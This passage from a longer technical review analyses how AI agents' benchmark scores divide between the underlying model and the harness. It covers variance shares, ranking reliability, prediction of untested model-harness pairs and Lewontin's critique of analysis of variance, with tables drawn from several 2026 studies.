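All the variance shares so far describe differences among agents. A researcher can also split the variance of individual results, where each result is one agent's success or failure on one task. This changes every share, because some tasks are much harder than others.

In the two-by-two example, the agents solve 55% of tasks overall, so the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.55 × 0.45, or 2,475 in squared percentage points. The model still contributes 169, but its share of the total falls from 83% to 7%. The harness's share falls from 12% to 1% and the pair's from 4% to 0.4%, even though the models and harnesses are the same. Task difficulty and luck account for the other 92%.

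*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in 29,923 results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in a similar way. The data cover nine benchmarks, 13 harnesses and 54 models, with each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model. A second column in the table shows only the three sources in Bulut's split, rescaled to total 100%.

| Source of variance | Share of all variance | Share among the three agent sources |
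|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty within a benchmark | 33% | |
| Differences between benchmarks | 26% | |
| Unexplained | 24% | |
| Harness doing better or worse on particular tasks | 5% | |
| Model | 3.3% | 53% |
| Harness | 2.0% | 32% |
| Pair | 0.9% | 15% |
| Other combinations | 6% | |

The same results can thus give a model share of 3% or 53%. The larger figure is more relevant to explaining why agents' scores on a benchmark differ, since all the agents face the same tasks and the effect of difficulty cancels when we compare them. For predicting whether an agent will finish a particular job, the smaller figure is more relevant, because the job's difficulty matters far more than the choice among these agents.

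The relative contributions of model and harness to score variance are very uncertain in this study. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate the effect of a good harness from that of an easy benchmark. In Hardy and colleagues' main fit, which uses a different statistical method from the one behind the table, the model variance is about 0.61 and the harness variance about 0.62, but the 95% interval for the harness variance runs from almost zero to 3.0. The researchers conclude that the data don't show which is larger.

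They are more confident that switching harness changes which tasks an agent solves, and put the probability at 84% that harnesses differ more than models do in which tasks suit them. The Shandong study found almost the opposite, that models had stable strengths and harnesses had few. Differences on particular tasks are easier to explain on the leaderboard, which mostly compares a general harness with one built for the benchmark, often with different tools, whereas the Shandong study compared three general coding harnesses.

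Hardy and colleagues also used the variances to estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks models. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1, and for *n* tasks and *a* harnesses it is

reliability = *V*model / ( *V*model + *V*task-model / *n* + *V*pair / *a* + *V*residual / (*n* · *a*) )

Each *V* is a variance, and *V*task-model measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but only adding harnesses shrinks the pair term. For Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, the reliability was 0.148, and unlimited similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

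Reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete agents. It was higher for agents because differences between harnesses then count as part of what the benchmark measures. A leaderboard can therefore be very good at finding the best agent but poor at finding the best model.

With Bulut's variances, the same formula gives a higher reliability for models, 0.94 for the SWE-bench core and 0.96 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, assuming unlimited tasks and a single harness. Part of the difference arises because Hardy and colleagues had only two or three harnesses per benchmark, which makes their variances for model-harness pairs hard to estimate. Their models may also have been closer in ability, and any benchmark ranks similar models less reliably.

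Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of concentrating them in one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their estimated model effects also agreed with rankings on four other agent benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with a mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79 compared with 0.46. However, three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, and the improvement was not clearly distinguishable from chance on any single benchmark.

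## Predicting the score of an untested model and harness pair

A developer choosing an agent often knows how a model has done in other harnesses and how a harness has done with other models, but has no score for the pair. Predicting that score would save money, since Ge and colleagues put the average cost of one SWE-bench Verified run at $350 to $500.

### Held-out leaderboard runs

Bulut tested predictions for untested pairs with the mixed model that produced the variance shares. The pair effect of an untested pair is unknown, so Bulut's formula sets it to zero and widens the margin of error.

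For SWE-bench Verified, Bulut split the 166 runs at random into five groups and predicted the scores in each group from a fit to the other four. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut left out one run at a time. The table groups the mean absolute errors, in percentage points, by which parts of the held-out agent appeared in the runs used for the fit.

| Benchmark | Parts seen in other runs | Held-out runs | Overall mean | Mean of the same model's runs | Model and harness effects |
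|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Both, but never together | 36 | 19.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | One | 83 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 11.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Neither | 23 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Both | 102 | 18.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One | 31 | | | 10.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Neither | 8 | | | 19.6 |

When the model and the harness have each been tested in other pairs, knowing the model cuts the prediction error by 12 to 14 points. Knowing the harness as well adds little on average, cutting the error by another 0.8 points on Terminal-Bench and not at all on SWE-bench.

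Harnesses still had a substantial effect in the connected core of the SWE-bench runs, where the variance was 0.85 for harness effects and 0.31 for pair effects. If a model's effect were known exactly, also knowing the harness effect exactly would roughly halve the remaining uncertainty in ability, from √(0.85 + 0.31), or 1.08 logits, to √0.31, or 0.56. The public data are probably too sparse to estimate harness effects that precisely, since most of the harnesses ran only one model.

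One simple rule adds the model's average score to the harness's average and subtracts the overall mean. This predicts worse than ignoring the harness's record, with an error of 13.7 points on SWE-bench and 12.1 on Terminal-Bench, probably because some harnesses have run mostly with strong models. Suppose the overall mean is 50% and a harness averages 70% only because strong models used it. For a model that also averages 70%, the rule predicts 90%, because it counts the strength of the models twice.

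The errors rise to about 11 points when only the model or only the harness has been tested before. On SWE-bench, it must usually have been the harness, because the mean of the same model's runs predicted scores hardly better than the overall mean. Using the harness's other scores cut the error from 16.1 points to 11.2. Some of that improvement probably comes from indirect information about the model, since people tend to run a harness with models of about the same age.

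A newly released model has no record in any harness, so on release day a forecaster usually has to rely on something else, such as the release date or a capability index. Bulut's random splits also let the fit use runs from after the one it was predicting. The errors for agents whose model and harness were both unfamiliar are less informative. The 23 such runs on SWE-bench happened to score close to the average, so the error of 11.7 makes the fit look more accurate than it is, and Terminal-Bench had only eight such runs.

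Some of the 7.4-point error would remain even if the pair effect were known. The error was still 4.6 points on 24 held-out SWE-bench runs for which the fit included another run of the same pair. Given the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, chance alone would produce a difference of less than 2 points. Changes in harness versions or in the number of attempts probably account for much of the rest.

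In Bulut's simulated leaderboards, the prediction error for untested pairs was about 5 points when pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and 14 to 15 points when the standard deviation was 1.0. Real standard deviations are between 0.3 and 0.6. If developers tuned their models much more closely to particular harnesses, records from other pairs would be much less useful for predicting scores.

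A short test is an alternative to predicting a pair's score from existing records. Across Bulut's held-out SWE-bench runs, taking the percentage solved on 25 random tasks gave an average error of 7.0 points, about the same as predicting an untested pair without running it. Choosing each task to match the current estimate of the agent's ability cut the error to 3.2 points. Ge and colleagues' prediction for 30 untested pairs was off by 0.79 logits on average. Random testing reached that accuracy after about ten tasks, fewer than the 25 in Bulut's runs.

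### The reference-harness check

If model effects carry over between harnesses, results from many different harnesses should agree with results from a single fixed one. Bulut checked this on Terminal-Bench, using Terminus 2 as the fixed harness, and found a correlation of .95 and a rank correlation of .93. If abilities are normally distributed, a correlation of .95 means that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order in both sets of results about 90% of the time.

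This agreement is good evidence that scores in a reference harness reflect more than how well models suit that harness. Ge and colleagues found similar agreement with a different fitting method. But the models varied widely in ability, and agreement would be lower among close competitors. The comparison also used the same 89 tasks for both rankings, so it doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other tasks.

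### A complete grid of models and harnesses

Leaderboards lack results for so many model and harness pairs that it is hard to tell whether a harness's record is uninformative or just incomplete. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoided these gaps by running ten models in all seven of its harnesses, which included Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Each pair attempted 274 tasks once, such as preparing reports and updating records, and got partial credit for each part it completed.

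Their published averages can be used to predict each pair's score from the scores of the other pairs. For nine of the ten models, predicting with the overall mean gives a mean absolute error of 3.0 points. Using the model's average in the other six harnesses reduces the error to 2.0, and adding a harness effect reduces it to 1.8. When the tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, is included, the error is about 3.3 points with or without the harness effect. A harness's scores with other models therefore improve the prediction little, even when every other pair has been tested.

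Qwen's score in the Goose harness shows how badly such a prediction can fail. Qwen averaged 57 points out of 100 in other harnesses, and the other nine models did about as well in Goose as elsewhere, so its predicted score in Goose is about 57, but it scored 25.9. A trial on a few dozen tasks would have exposed the error.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether it helps to choose a harness separately for each model. They chose the harnesses using one set of tasks and measured the results on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Choosing a harness for each model therefore matters more to someone who can't use partly finished work.

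A harness's success with other models is a poor guide to choosing one for an untested model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, each of the three harnesses had the highest success rate on hard tasks with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for the lead with the remaining model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 model and harness pairs and reports that the best harness for each of Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek changed from one benchmark to another. Kimi was the exception, scoring highest with the openJiuwen harness on all three benchmarks.

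### Predicting single tasks

Ge and colleagues used their additive formula to predict whether an untested pair would solve each task. They compared its AUC with the AUC of a baseline that used only the share of other agents that solved the task, and with an upper bound from a fit that included the pair's results.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Untested pair | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
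| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

The predictions covered 80% to 88% of the distance from the baseline to the upper bound. They don't show how much the harness contributed, because the baseline leaves out both the model and the harness.

A new task has no past results, so its difficulty has to be estimated from its content. Ge and colleagues had a language model grade each task on features such as how easy a solution is to check. They used a second model to convert the task's text into a list of numbers, then estimated difficulty from the grades and these numbers with ridge regression. On new SWE-bench Verified tasks, the AUC was 0.841, compared with 0.718 for a baseline that used only the agent's average success rate and 0.945 for a fit that used the actual results.

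The inputs included the official fix and the hidden tests, which a benchmark builder has but a programmer facing a new bug like the one in `kernS` does not. With the graded features alone, the AUC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 when the language model was given only the bug report. Predictions for an entire new benchmark were weaker still, with an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, a test of making programs faster. Fits made with access to the results reached about 0.91 on both.

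### Rankings and absolute scores

Rankings are often easier to predict than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used public results from eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses to test whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks could predict its score on all of them. The table shows the accuracy of these predictions for agents with a harness already in the data and for agents with a new harness, using the best task-selection method for each benchmark.

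| Agent's harness | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the data | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| New | 0.92 | 0.65 |

In a new harness, the predictions put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. On Online-Mind2Web, the R² was negative while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. This can happen when the predictions are all too high or all too low. If three agents score 40%, 45% and 50% and the predictions are 55%, 60% and 65%, the order is perfect, but R² is negative because guessing the average of 45% for every agent would be far more accurate.

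Ndzomga's result supports using shorter tests in unfamiliar harnesses, but not skipping the tests. It does not show that a model keeps its rank when it moves to a new harness, because the agents in the new harness had attempted part of the benchmark, typically 30% to 56% of the tasks under the method Ndzomga recommends. Those tasks also count towards the full score, which raises the correlation.

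Hardy and colleagues estimated how well model rankings carry over from one harness to another. Their measure is roughly the correlation between models' results in two harnesses on the same tasks, and it ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. If abilities are normally distributed, two random models would keep their order 55% of the time at 0.15 and 82% of the time at 0.85. The estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58. A short test may still rank agents well on that benchmark even if a model's rank in one harness barely predicts its rank in another.

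### A capability index plus properties of the system

A developer can describe a harness before testing it, for example by how many copies of the model it runs and how they communicate. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success from such properties and a general capability index. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using models from three companies, six agent benchmarks, and five designs ranging from a single agent to teams of agents that check each other's work.

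The formula had an R² of 0.373 on held-out combinations, so its typical error was still about 79% as large as the error from guessing the average. The capability index, the number of tools and the number of agents gave an R² of 0.360 by themselves, and the other terms, including measures of coordination, added only 0.013. Replacing the index with each model's average score as a single agent on the same benchmarks raised the R² to 0.413. The correlation between the index and that average score was only 0.45.

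The formula was better at choosing a design. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 54% using capability alone and 20% by chance. However, the models and benchmarks in those combinations also appeared in the data used to fit the formula.

In a harder test, Kim, Gu and colleagues predicted the success rates of three new models on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark. The formula gave all three the same forecast because each had an index value of 75, which was slightly above the range used in the fit.

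| Design | Forecast for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Separate agents, results combined | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Team with a coordinator | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Team of equals | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Coordinator plus direct discussion | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The average error was 7.7 points overall and 13.8 for single agents. The formula ranked the last design first for all three models, but that design was not the best for any of them. Guessing 42% for all 15 results would have given an error of 4.6 points, though nobody could have known that number beforehand.

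A single index also can't show how much a model will benefit from a particular harness feature. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave models a prewritten plan for each customer-service task and compared the results with those from shuffled text of the same length. The plans raised success by 7.2 points on average (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). DeepSeek Flash and Qwen gained the most, while Kimi gained almost nothing, although its success rate without a plan was similar to theirs.

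A few measurements of the system seem to help more than a description of it. *AIRA_2* (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro to fit a curve for how a research agent's performance grows with time and with the number of copies of the model that share the work. It then kept the part of the curve for the number of copies and adjusted the rest using runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro with only one or two copies. The adjusted curve predicted Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with eight copies well (R² = 0.92), but the two models are closely related, and a less similar model might not follow the same curve.

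Results from other benchmarks can also be used to predict a pair's score. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses a method based on BenchPress to predict half of each model and harness pair's benchmark scores from the other half. The typical error varies by benchmark and can be as small as about 6 points, similar to Bulut's errors for untested pairs.

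## What the model's share means and what it does not

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut estimated variances of 2.40 for the model, 0.22 for the harness and 0.10 for the pair, so the model accounts for 88% of the variance in ability. This share describes how the 143 submitted runs differed from each other, not how much of an agent's success came from its model. It could have been very different if developers had submitted other agents.

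### Closer models in the same harnesses

A buyer might be choosing among a few leading models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 0.3 logits, or a variance of 0.09. On a task where the average model in this group has a 50% chance of success, a model one standard deviation better has a 57% chance. The 0.09 is invented for illustration, but the harness and pair variances in the table are Bulut's.

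| Models compared | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs | 2.40 (88%) | 0.22 (8%) | 0.10 (4%) |
| Close group (illustration) | 0.09 (22%) | 0.22 (54%) | 0.10 (24%) |

The harnesses have the same effects in both rows. The model's share falls from 88% to 22% only because the models differ less from one another. The harness's share is larger than the model's when the variance among models is below 0.22, a standard deviation of about 0.47 logits.

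The model can therefore have by far the larger effect on performance across generations, while the harness matters more among frontier models that are nearly equal. Whether the harness does matter more also depends on how much the harnesses differ. In the Shandong experiments, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were only 0.2 points apart on average, so for a buyer choosing between those two, even a small difference between models could exceed the difference between harnesses.

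The tasks in SWE-bench Verified separate stronger agents from weaker ones much less consistently when only the top agents are compared. Liu and colleagues measured this consistency using a statistic with a maximum of 1. On the same 500 tasks, it was 0.994 for all 134 submissions they analysed but 0.475 for the top ten.

Narrowing the set of models can also change how much the harness appears to matter. Wang and colleagues measured the variance from changing the harness while keeping the model fixed, and the variance from changing the model while keeping the harness fixed. For finding facts in long patient histories, the ratio of harness variance to model variance was 0.64 with all five of their models but 1.45 with the three in their main results table. Their published averages suggest two reasons. Dropping the other two models, including the weakest, cut the variance among models by about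 40%. It also raised the variance among harnesses by about 80%, because those two models had gained much less from the better harnesses. The illustration above is simplified because it keeps the harness variance at 0.22. On the other three kinds of medical task, changing the model still mattered more than changing the harness, even with only three models.

### The case for disclosing the harness

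*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026) makes the best-known argument that the harness matters more than the model. Zhang and colleagues call this claim the Binding Constraint Thesis and limit it to long tasks and frontier models of comparable ability.

The theoretical argument treats the harness as a controller, like one that keeps a machine on course. The harness determines whether relevant information stays in the model's context and how quickly an error message reaches the model. This explains why a bad harness can ruin a good model's work, but measurements are needed to establish whether the harnesses people actually use differ more than the models do.

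Their leading example is the 9.5-point gain of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.9% in a standard harness to 55.4% in Claude Code. The comparison isn't controlled, because the lower score comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard (±3.6 points), while Quesma (2026) lists the higher one as self-reported. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 51.4% for the same model in Terminus 2, which offers only a terminal. The model made more than half of the gain with this plain harness, so some of the gap could come from test conditions or from a weakness in the standard harness. Zhang and colleagues compare the gain with the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard harness, but those six represent only a narrow part of the field. Scores on Scale's full leaderboard range from 1.5% to 61.5%, though not all under the same conditions.

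Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models in three versions of a harness on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal version keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool call. The improved version shortens the history and handles errors better, and the full version also checks the model's work at each step and can return to an earlier state. The average variance from changing the harness was 7.8 times the average variance from changing the model. When these scores are split in the same way as Bulut's data, the model accounts for 3% of the variance, the harness for 88% and the pairing of the two for 9%, almost the reverse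 of the Terminal-Bench result.

The study's design accounts for much of that reversal. Zhang and colleagues chose models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of each other, and built the harnesses to differ in several important ways. They say that the ratio of 7.8 is not universal.

The differences between the models are also less certain than they look. The two runs of each pair never differed by more than one point, but at the noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two runs on 100 tasks would typically differ by about four points. If the true noise is that large, it could account for the entire spread among the models and for many of the six changes in model order the paper reports, three of which involve a gap of half a point, or one attempt in 200. It could not explain why all three models gained 8.5 to 13 points between the minimal and full versions.

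The weakest part of the thesis is the word "comparable". If harnesses have any effect, some group of models will be similar enough for the harness to matter more than the model, so someone could make the thesis true just by choosing such a group. The thesis is a real claim about agents only if someone sets a standard of comparability in advance and measures it separately. Zhang and colleagues list this as an open problem, because the leaderboards they used to judge comparability also depend on harnesses.

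Their practical proposals don't depend on the thesis. They want model comparisons to use one of two designs. In a locked-harness design, every model runs in the same specified harness. In a factorial design, at least two models each run in at least two harnesses, and the researchers report the variance from each source and how often the models' ranking changes. Every submission would also include a "harness card" that lists settings such as tools, context limits, retry rules and permissions. This would have helped with the Claude Opus 4.5 example, where readers can't tell which differences produced the 9.5 points.

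### When one reference harness is enough

A ranking from a locked harness strictly applies only to that harness, but such rankings often hold elsewhere, as the 0.95 correlation with Terminus 2 suggests. They can hold even when the harness share is large, because a harness that raises every model's ability by the same amount doesn't change their order. Only pair effects can change it. With one harness and unlimited tasks, the reliability formula from Hardy and colleagues reduces to the model variance divided by the sum of the model and pair variances. This is 0.96 for all the Terminal-Bench models, but 0.09 / 0.19, or 0.47, for the close group. If abilities are normally distributed, two random models from the close group keep their order in a new harness only about 66% of the time, compared with 91% for all the models.

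One reference harness is therefore good enough for tracking progress or separating strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor way to choose between two leading models. A factorial test is worth the extra work for that choice. For the same reason, Hardy and colleagues advise re-estimating a benchmark's reliability whenever the set of competing models changes.

Some changes in rank reflect score differences too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a search tool to the harness reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The tool raised models' scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. If both models had the tool, their scores must have been nearly equal without it.

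### Lewontin's objection

A deeper problem would remain even with a better sample of agents. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to attempts to measure how much genes and environment each determine human traits. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But when one of them only prepares mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be an absurd way to divide the credit.

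An agent needs both a model and a harness to solve any task. A model without a harness can write a fix for `kernS` but can't apply it or run anything, and a harness without a model has no commands to run. If an agent solves 70% of its tasks with both parts and none when the model, the harness or both are missing, the variance of these four scores splits into exactly one third for the model, one third for the harness and one third for their interaction. The split would be the same if the agent solved 5% or 95%, so these shares don't measure how good the model or the harness is.

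Lewontin explained that an analysis of variance replaces the original question, how to divide up a result, with the question of how to divide up differences from an average. The answer then depends on which cases are in the population, and he called this a "local analysis". A trait can be completely heritable in one population and still change a great deal when the environment does, which is why doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism. Similarly, a model share of 88% doesn't mean that a new harness would make little difference. GLM 5.1 went from 19.3% to 71.2% when Zheng and colleagues changed how it submitted its patches.

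He also pointed out that removing a source of variance can increase the total. In the earlier two-by-two example, model A scored 70 and 66 in the two harnesses and model B scored 50 and 34. The harness accounted for 12% of the total variance of 203, but that share does not predict how the variance would change if everyone used the same harness. It would fall to 100 with harness 1 and rise to 256 with harness 2, where the models' scores are further apart.

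Lewontin allowed an exception for effects that simply add, because the difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment and the analysis measures something more general. Bulut's small pair effects suggest that agents' results are fairly close to additive in logits. Even with additive effects, though, the shares would still depend on which models and harnesses were sampled, as they do in the close-group illustration. Lewontin also warned that a narrow range of cases usually hides interactions. Public leaderboards probably have this problem, since developers have little reason to submit a model and harness that work badly together.

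Later writers have mostly refined Lewontin's argument. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that it makes no sense to credit a single organism's trait to genes or to environment. It allows that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population, but argues that analysis of variance is a bad way to measure even that. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for confusing the effect of a category with the measurable factors behind it. The same mistake is easy to make with agents. A developer can't tell from an average effect for "Claude Code" whether its instructions, its tools or its handling of long histories produced the gain.

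### Causal questions that have answers

A particular swap has a well-defined causal effect. For example, the Center for AI Safety moved three OpenAI models from the Terminus 2 agent harness to Codex on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

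The effect of Codex differs for each of the three models. The gain from using the larger model also depends on the harness. Replacing GPT-5.4 nano with GPT-5.4 adds 13.1 points in Terminus 2 but only 2.6 in Codex.

A developer who moved from GPT-5.4 nano in Terminus 2 to GPT-5.4 in Codex would gain 17.3 points. The model's share of that gain depends on which change comes first. If the model changes first, it accounts for 13.1 points and the harness for 4.2. If the harness changes first, it accounts for 14.7 points and the model for 2.6. Averaging the two orders gives the model about 8 points and the harness about 9, but this split is a convention that no further experiment could show to be correct. The developer can still learn everything needed for a decision from the four scores, one for each combination of model and harness.

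Researchers can also measure the average effect of a swap over a stated set of models and tasks, or the effect of one part of a harness, as Kim and colleagues did with editing tools. In either case, the researchers must decide which model runs in which harness. Bulut says that none of the effects in his leaderboard analysis are causal, because teams choose their models and harnesses together. A harness may look good because skilled teams picked it and tuned it to their model.

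Lewontin wanted biologists to study what he called the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. He thought this was impossible for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. Such a table is much easier to build for agents, since a researcher can run the same weights in as many harnesses as the budget allows. Researchers can then see how scores change when they swap the model or the harness, which they can't learn from a variance share.
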